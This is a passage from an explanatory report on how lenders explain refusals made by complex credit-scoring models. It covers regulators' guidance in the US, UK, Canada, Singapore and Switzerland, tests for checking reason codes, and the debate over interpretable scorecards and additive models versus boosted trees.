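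Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Some banks use their own models to calculate how much they must hold, and the paper cites Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, as having used machine learning for this. A model that understates risk would leave such a bank with too little capital. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain risks and exposures, or imposing a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own calculations can reduce its capital requirement.

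Most of these safeguards are more likely to catch bad scores than false reasons. A circuit breaker trips when the model behaves strangely, but it would not catch a letter that leaves out the main reason for a decision. A supervisor's waiver of this kind also could not release an American lender from Regulation B, which requires accurate reasons no matter how well the model predicts.

### The American guidance of 2026

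SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main American guidance for fifteen years, until the agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with what Davis Polk's *Visual memo* calls a more principles-based approach. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor control of models. Inaccurate reasons in a refusal letter would be such a violation, so this exception matters more to customers than the rest of the document.

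The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one way to judge a model's design when studying its theory is impractical. It contains no test for the reasons a model's owner gives to customers. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew two more specific documents, the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and a 2021 booklet for examiners. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the booklet's expectation that banks decide whether a hard-to-assess model is explainable enough for its use. The OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

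In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework for examiners on "super intelligence", its new name for AI. The framework covers credit decisions but is meant mainly for generative AI and agents, so a boosted tree model stays under the April guidance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it rates the risk of a particular use of AI, and notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

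*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in June that examiners had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, got their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI in September.

### Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland

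The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety and soundness of banks, published its principles in 2023. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the PRA defines explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and treats a lack of explainability as part of a model's complexity. The PRA also expects banks to tell a model's users, who arguably include complaint handlers, about the model's limitations.

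Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has gone further in its revised *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Firms asked for more guidance on explainability during the consultation, and OSFI added guidance throughout the model lifecycle. An earlier draft expected validators to make sure the people concerned could understand the model. The current version covers only deposit-taking institutions, but the new one also covers insurers and prohibits no particular type of model, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release*. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) notes that the new version applies equally to models a firm builds and those it buys.

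The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) guidelines cover all AI, including generative AI, which the American agencies left out. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) reproduces the original MAS proposal, which covered oversight, risk systems, controls throughout a model's life, and staff skills. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect in two stages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Separate MAS principles on AI come closer to a duty to the customer, because they call for ways for people to ask about an AI-driven decision, appeal it and have it reviewed.

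The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, made explainability a key point of its December 2024 guidance, according to CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, in practice, FINMA looked more closely at systems whose decisions a firm had to justify to clients, staff, investors, auditors or FINMA itself. It wanted to know what drove the results and how the system behaved under different conditions, so that the results could be judged for plausibility and robustness.

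| Authority | Status in December 2026 | Position on explaining models |
|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies | Guidance of April 2026, not enforceable | Interpretability measures are one option for judging a model's design |
| PRA | Principles of 2023 | Poor explainability makes a model more complex; users should know its limits |
| OSFI | New guideline from May 2027 | Explainability guidance throughout the model lifecycle |
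| MAS | Final guidelines, in force from October 2027 and October 2028 | Separate principles call for customers to be able to ask about and appeal decisions |
| FINMA | Guidance of December 2024 | Closer review where a firm must justify decisions to others |

None of the positions in the table prescribes a post-hoc method or sets a level of accuracy for one. A 2025 paper from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, is more direct. It suggests that an insurer could make the use of a complex system conditional on tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising their limits. If the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, the insurer could consider a simpler model instead.

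### Checking the reasons before the letters go out

If a bank wants software to produce the reasons for refusals by its new boosted tree model, a validator would need to test that software separately, even if the model has already passed its ordinary validation.

The validator starts from the bank's written rule for choosing the reference, then recalculates a sample of refusals with other reasonable references and counts how often the leading reason changes. A high count doesn't prove the bank's choice wrong, but it means the bank needs a good argument for it. The bank also has to update the reference when the cutoff changes. If Joan's bank had raised its cutoff from 160 to 180, it would now refuse most of the applicants who "only just passed" with an average of 165 points.

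To test stability, the validator runs the explanation software several times on the same record, then again after tiny changes to the data. The test is whether the reasons change, not how far the numbers move. A near-tie between the first and second reasons is harmless if the letter lists both, but one between the fourth and fifth is more serious when the letter has room for only four. The validator should also check whether the score itself jumps, because if it does, the problem lies in the model and better explanation software won't help.

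The simplest direct test of the model is to check that the contributions add up to the difference in score and, if the method guarantees it, that any input the model ignores gets zero. Next, the validator changes the cited factors to the reference's values and reruns the model, then does the same for factors the letter left out. In the earlier four-factor example, this would flag utilisation, and the bank would have to justify leaving it out.

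The test must be one that the software could fail. Shanklin and colleagues showed that a test can share the software's assumptions so closely that the software always gets a perfect score. The neighbour test from the FinRegLab evaluation is a useful second check.

Every input needs a reason code, and the code has to be true in whichever direction the input counted. A validator can test this by taking the reference record and worsening a single input until the model refuses it. Because only that input has changed, the letter should give one reason, and it should be the code for that input. The validator can repeat this for each input, then trace a sample of real letters back to the customers' data.

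American law regulates the result more than the testing:

| Check | What US credit law requires | What is good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A method whose results are substantially similar to those of an example in the commentary | Setting the rule in advance, trying alternatives, updating it with the cutoff |
| Stability | Nothing specific | Repeated runs, small changes to the data, comparison after retraining |
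| Direct tests | Reasons that accurately describe the factors scored | Altered records and comparison with real applicants |
| Reason codes | Specific reasons, with no principal reason left out | Planted faults and tracing letters back to the data |

A bank that skips the good practices in the right-hand column breaks no rule if its letters are accurate, but it would have trouble showing that they are. Examiners can also instruct a particular firm to follow good practice, as the CFPB's did when they told car lenders to test their methods. In Switzerland, FINMA's interest in robustness comes closest to the stability check.

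### Arguments over flexibility

CDBF calls strict rules paradoxical because existing guidance, applied literally, would effectively ban the most advanced models, including ones that might help banks manage risk better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that customers could lose too, since a complex model, if it is more accurate, could safely approve some people whom a simpler model would refuse. The American agencies also have a practical reason for flexibility, because a check that suits a national card issuer may be of little use to a small bank with one simple model.

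The difficulty is deciding how large a gap in explainability to accept. CDBF is sympathetic to the proposal but urges caution about the idea of a gap that is "not too great". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI by themselves, especially those about agents.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports complaints about the OCC's November framework from Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation. The group said the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and overlooks the principle that directors and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. The framework does discuss their role, but according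 to Morrison Foerster's summary, it only describes what they "may" do.

Better Markets also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons, so the guarantee would add little unless it set a higher standard for those reasons. The audits would add more, because the validators who can test a stated reason usually work for the bank.

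## Would a simpler model remove the problem?

A simpler model would remove part of the problem. If a model's structure shows how each input affected the score, the lender doesn't need a separate explanation method that might get this wrong. The lender still has to decide which reasons to send, and some customers will still have no way to get approved. The simpler model may also be less accurate. On credit data, the loss of accuracy ranges from none to substantial, depending largely on which simple model is used.

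### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for interpretable models. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Her argument runs:

1. Post-hoc explanations of black boxes are unreliable.
2. On structured data with meaningful inputs, interpretable models are often just as accurate.
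3. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

She suggests turning the conclusion into a rule that would bar firms from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would require firms that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Must a post-hoc explanation be wrong?

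Rudin supports the first premise by arguing that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so the firm wouldn't need the original. If the explanation matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten. Even an explanation that always makes the same predictions as the model can reach them from different inputs. Her example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, with an explanation that uses race.

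This is a strong objection to LIME, which does build an imitation of the model. It is weaker against Shapley values because, as Zest AI points out, an analyst can calculate them by running the lender's own model. A statement about a model can also be true without reproducing all of it. "You would have passed if you had used less than half of your card limits" is exactly true of Joan's scorecard, though it leaves out almost everything else in the scorecard. So the dilemma doesn't prove that every post-hoc explanation is wrong.

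Nobody can check a stated reason by reading a complex model, so a bad explanation looks much like a good one. In the FinRegLab evaluation, a poor tool would have given a lender four plausible factors per applicant, just as a good tool would.

### Models that people can read

The scorecard is the oldest candidate. Rudin describes software that builds very short ones by searching for whole-number points, between −10 and 10, that minimise

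average prediction loss + λ × number of inputs used

The setting λ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up to drop an input. Searching for the best scorecard is hard because the points must be whole numbers. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression is easier but tends to give a less accurate scorecard.

An additive model replaces each column of points with a curve:

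log-odds of default = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes how one popular type, the explainable boosting machine, learns its curves. The software fits a small tree using only the first input, then fits another to the remaining errors using only the second, and so on through the list. It repeats this for up to ten thousand rounds, making a small correction each time. The trees for card utilisation add up to one curve, which the developer can plot. Joan's estimate is b plus the height of each curve at her own values. Developers can also add terms for pairs of inputs, which brings back the joint effects that make ordinary boosted trees hard to explain.

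A developer can constrain the curves to move in only one direction. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, do this with steps. One of their inputs is an outside risk estimate, where a higher number means lower risk. Everyone with a recorded estimate starts at −1.094. An estimate below 81 adds 0.768 to the risk, below 76 another 0.595, below 71 another 0.748 and below 64 another 0.782. Someone with an estimate of 73 gets a total of 0.269, and someone with 33 gets 1.799. The software cannot give any step a negative value, so a worse estimate can never lower the risk.

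Constrained boosted trees apply the same idea to a more complex model. Normally the software makes whichever split most improves the predictions. If the developer sets a rule that more missed payments can never lower the predicted risk, the software rejects any split that breaks the rule. It also limits the values further down the tree so that later splits can't break it. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, recommends constraining only inputs whose direction of effect is clear from economic reasoning and earlier research.

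These constrained trees are not fully interpretable, because the constraint guarantees only the direction of each input's effect. The inputs still interact, so no single curve shows how an input affects the result, and the lender still needs Shapley values or something similar to find the reasons for its decision.

### Accuracy on credit data

Researchers usually compare credit models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

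| Data | Logistic regression | Additive model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit, original inputs | 0.771 | not tested | 0.782 |
| FICO home-equity credit, inputs divided into ranges | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| LendingClub loans | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.719 | not tested | 0.775 |
| FinRegLab's US credit records | 0.820 | not tested | 0.871 |

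The first two rows come from a public contest. In 2018 FICO, which produces the main American consumer credit score, released about 10,000 home-equity credit applications and asked entrants to predict defaults and explain the predictions. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), FICO showed the explanations to data scientists and asked them to guess each model's output, with 70% of the marks for accuracy and 30% for speed. Rudin's team entered an additive model and won an award.

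In the fuller comparison by Chen, Lin and colleagues, including Rudin, dividing the inputs into ranges improved on plain logistic regression more than switching to boosted trees did. When all the models used the divided inputs, the three in the table performed almost equally well. *AI Explainability 360* reports that a model with only two rules, each with three conditions, classified 72% of cases correctly, compared with about 74% for the best models.

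The FICO data suit the argument for simpler models unusually well. There are only 23 inputs, and *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's original entry, notes that each is already meaningful, a condition under which most methods tend to perform alike. One of the inputs, the outside risk estimate, combines several risk markers, so a letter citing it would also need to explain the estimate.

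The LendingClub result is better evidence because Schwartz and colleagues trained on earlier loans and tested on later ones. The additive model slightly outperformed boosted trees, and ten of the 87 inputs were nearly enough to match the full models. But they didn't tune the models extensively, so the ranking of the three models means little.

On the Taiwanese data from *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, logistic regression fell well behind even when its inputs were prepared as for a scorecard. The paper also cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which models that combine many smaller models, as boosting does, scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher than logistic regression.

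FinRegLab's gap of 0.051, apparently the strongest evidence for complexity, may partly reflect the data used, because the boosted trees had about fifteen times as many inputs as the logistic regression. Blattner and Spiess also tested six models built by companies. One used only 20 inputs and was designed to be transparent, one combined four generalised linear models (the family that includes logistic regression), and one was a constrained boosted tree model. The published scores don't show which model was which, but all six reached at least 0.844 and five reached at least 0.863, within 0.008 of the best score. At least one of the transparent and combined linear models was therefore among those five.

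The evidence on constraints alone is more direct. Koklev trained boosted trees with and without constraints on five public datasets, using three software packages. On LendingClub, with about a million loans, AUC fell by an average of 0.1% of its value. It fell by 0.2% on Give Me Some Credit and by 1.1% on the Taiwanese card data. The largest fall was 2.4%, for Polish company bankruptcies, where he constrained 41 of 64 inputs. He constrained only three of eight on LendingClub, which may be partly why AUC fell so little there.

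Test results outside lending are consistent with this. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, found that an additive model with interactions ranked in the top third of methods on a large benchmark of tabular data. They also report that additive structure had an advantage when the test data differed from the training data, as a lender's new data would in a recession.

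The second premise therefore holds fairly well for additive models and constrained trees, but less well for plain logistic regression. Many studies that find a large benefit from machine learning compare it only with logistic regression.

### What a gap means in loans

Suppose 100,000 people apply and 15% of them would default, about the rate in FinRegLab's data. Assume the risk scores of defaulters and non-defaulters form two bell curves of equal width. A lender could approve 80,000 people and accept however many defaults follow, or set a default rate and approve as many people as that rate allows.

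| AUC | Defaults among 80,000 approved | People approved at a 6.3% default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.871 | 5,100 | 80,000 |
| 0.863 | 5,300 | 78,700 |
| 0.820 | 6,400 | 70,600 |

A gap of 0.008 means about 200 extra defaults or 1,300 fewer approvals. A large lender would notice that, but might reasonably accept it for a model that its staff can check. With a gap of 0.051, the lender would lose more than 9,000 approvals, and it would need a very good reason to accept that. These figures show only the rough scale, because real scores don't follow exact bell curves.

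Actual studies tend to find smaller effects. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) reports that machine learning improved accuracy by up to 2% over logistic regression on the same data, and that approvals rose as a result. Akoya's *The foundation beneath smarter credit* (2026), a blog post from a company that supplies financial data, cites FinRegLab research in which approvals rose by about 4% without more defaults. But that figure is for machine learning combined with bank account data, so the rise can't be attributed to the model alone.

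Banks that set their own capital requirements have another incentive to use machine learning. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates that it could cut those requirements by 12.4% to 17%.

### Thin files and the vendors' reply

The best argument for complex models is that they may identify good borrowers with thin credit files, meaning little borrowing history, whom a scorecard would refuse. A scorecard has few facts to use for these people, whereas a complex model can combine many weak signals. A 2025 FinRegLab study found that machine learning using both credit records and bank account data was the most accurate for every subgroup and approved the most people in most comparisons.

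Zest AI goes further, contending that choosing an interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy" and that switching to machine learning has in many cases raised approvals of Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% without raising risk. The first claim conflicts with the FICO and LendingClub results. The second comes from the company's own work with lenders, and its paper doesn't give the data or identify the models the lenders used before. Zest AI sells machine-learning models to lenders, so it gains if they believe both claims.

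Even a simple credit model may have a few dozen inputs, many of them ratios, and a large coefficient matters little if the input hardly varies between applicants. Working out what counted against someone therefore requires the data as well as the formula.

Both sides of the debate over simpler models have interests in it. Rudin, who argues for interpretable models, helped to build the one she cites from the FICO contest, and some companies sell interpretable modelling software. She warns that firms charging for each prediction could lose their profits if a simple public model worked as well.

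Some researchers try to get both benefits by adding a boosted correction to a scorecard. The model in the hybrid credit scoring paper reached an AUC of 0.776 on the Taiwanese data, level with boosted trees. But by the paper's own measure, the scorecard supplied at least 90% of the estimate for only 6.3% of borrowers. *findr* (2026) warns that a hybrid of this general kind can have clear coefficients while its opaque part accounts for most of the variation in scores.

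The opaque part may also matter most for the people complex models are supposed to help. In East African survey data, the hybrid relied heavily on its correction 18 percentage points more often for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points more often for people with at most primary education than for those with more. This evidence is weak because the model predicted who had a bank account, not who would default. A low scorecard estimate also tends to make the hybrid look more dependent on the correction, so groups with few bank accounts would tend to show this pattern anyway.

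None of this rules out an additive model for thin files. A lender could give one the same bank account data and see how many approvals it lost, which is roughly what Rudin's weaker proposal would require. Under her stronger rule, someone would have to decide how small a difference counts as equal performance. Following it would also take effort from lenders, as she concedes. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep the model as small as possible took significantly longer to train.

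### What a readable model leaves open

Even with a purely additive model, the lender has to choose a reference, and for Joan's four-line scorecard that choice alone determined whether the debt or her card utilisation ranked first.

The lender also needs a rule for picking reasons. Chen, Lin and colleagues sort their inputs into ten groups, each with its own small model, and take the two groups that add most to the risk and the two largest factors from each. For one applicant with an estimated default risk of 95.2%, the rule produced these four:

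- a recent delinquency;
- no more than 95% of accounts free of late payments;
- an average account age of 48 months or less;
- an average account age of 69 months or less.

The last two reasons are the same fact counted at two thresholds, so a customer would get only three distinct reasons. The rule also excludes every factor in the other eight groups, however much any one of them contributed. Every step of this model is open to inspection, but the list still needs editing before it could go in a letter.

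The wording of a reason can also be wrong. In the LendingClub model, Schwartz and colleagues found a pair term, combining income and loan size, that seemed to make high earners with small loans riskier than low earners with large ones. The separate curves for income and loan size both showed the expected pattern. The pair term only corrects those curves, so the combined effect may have been reasonable, but someone writing a reason from the pair term's graph alone would have got it backwards. In their tests, leaving out all pair terms barely reduced the model's performance.

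A readable model also helps the customer only if she gets to see it. US law lets a lender keep its scorecard secret, and Joan then learns no more than she would from well-chosen reasons for a neural network's decision. SCHUFA is a rare exception in publishing its points. Even applicants who can see the model may have no way to get a loan, because Kothari and colleagues found that even a logistic regression can leave some refused applicants without recourse.
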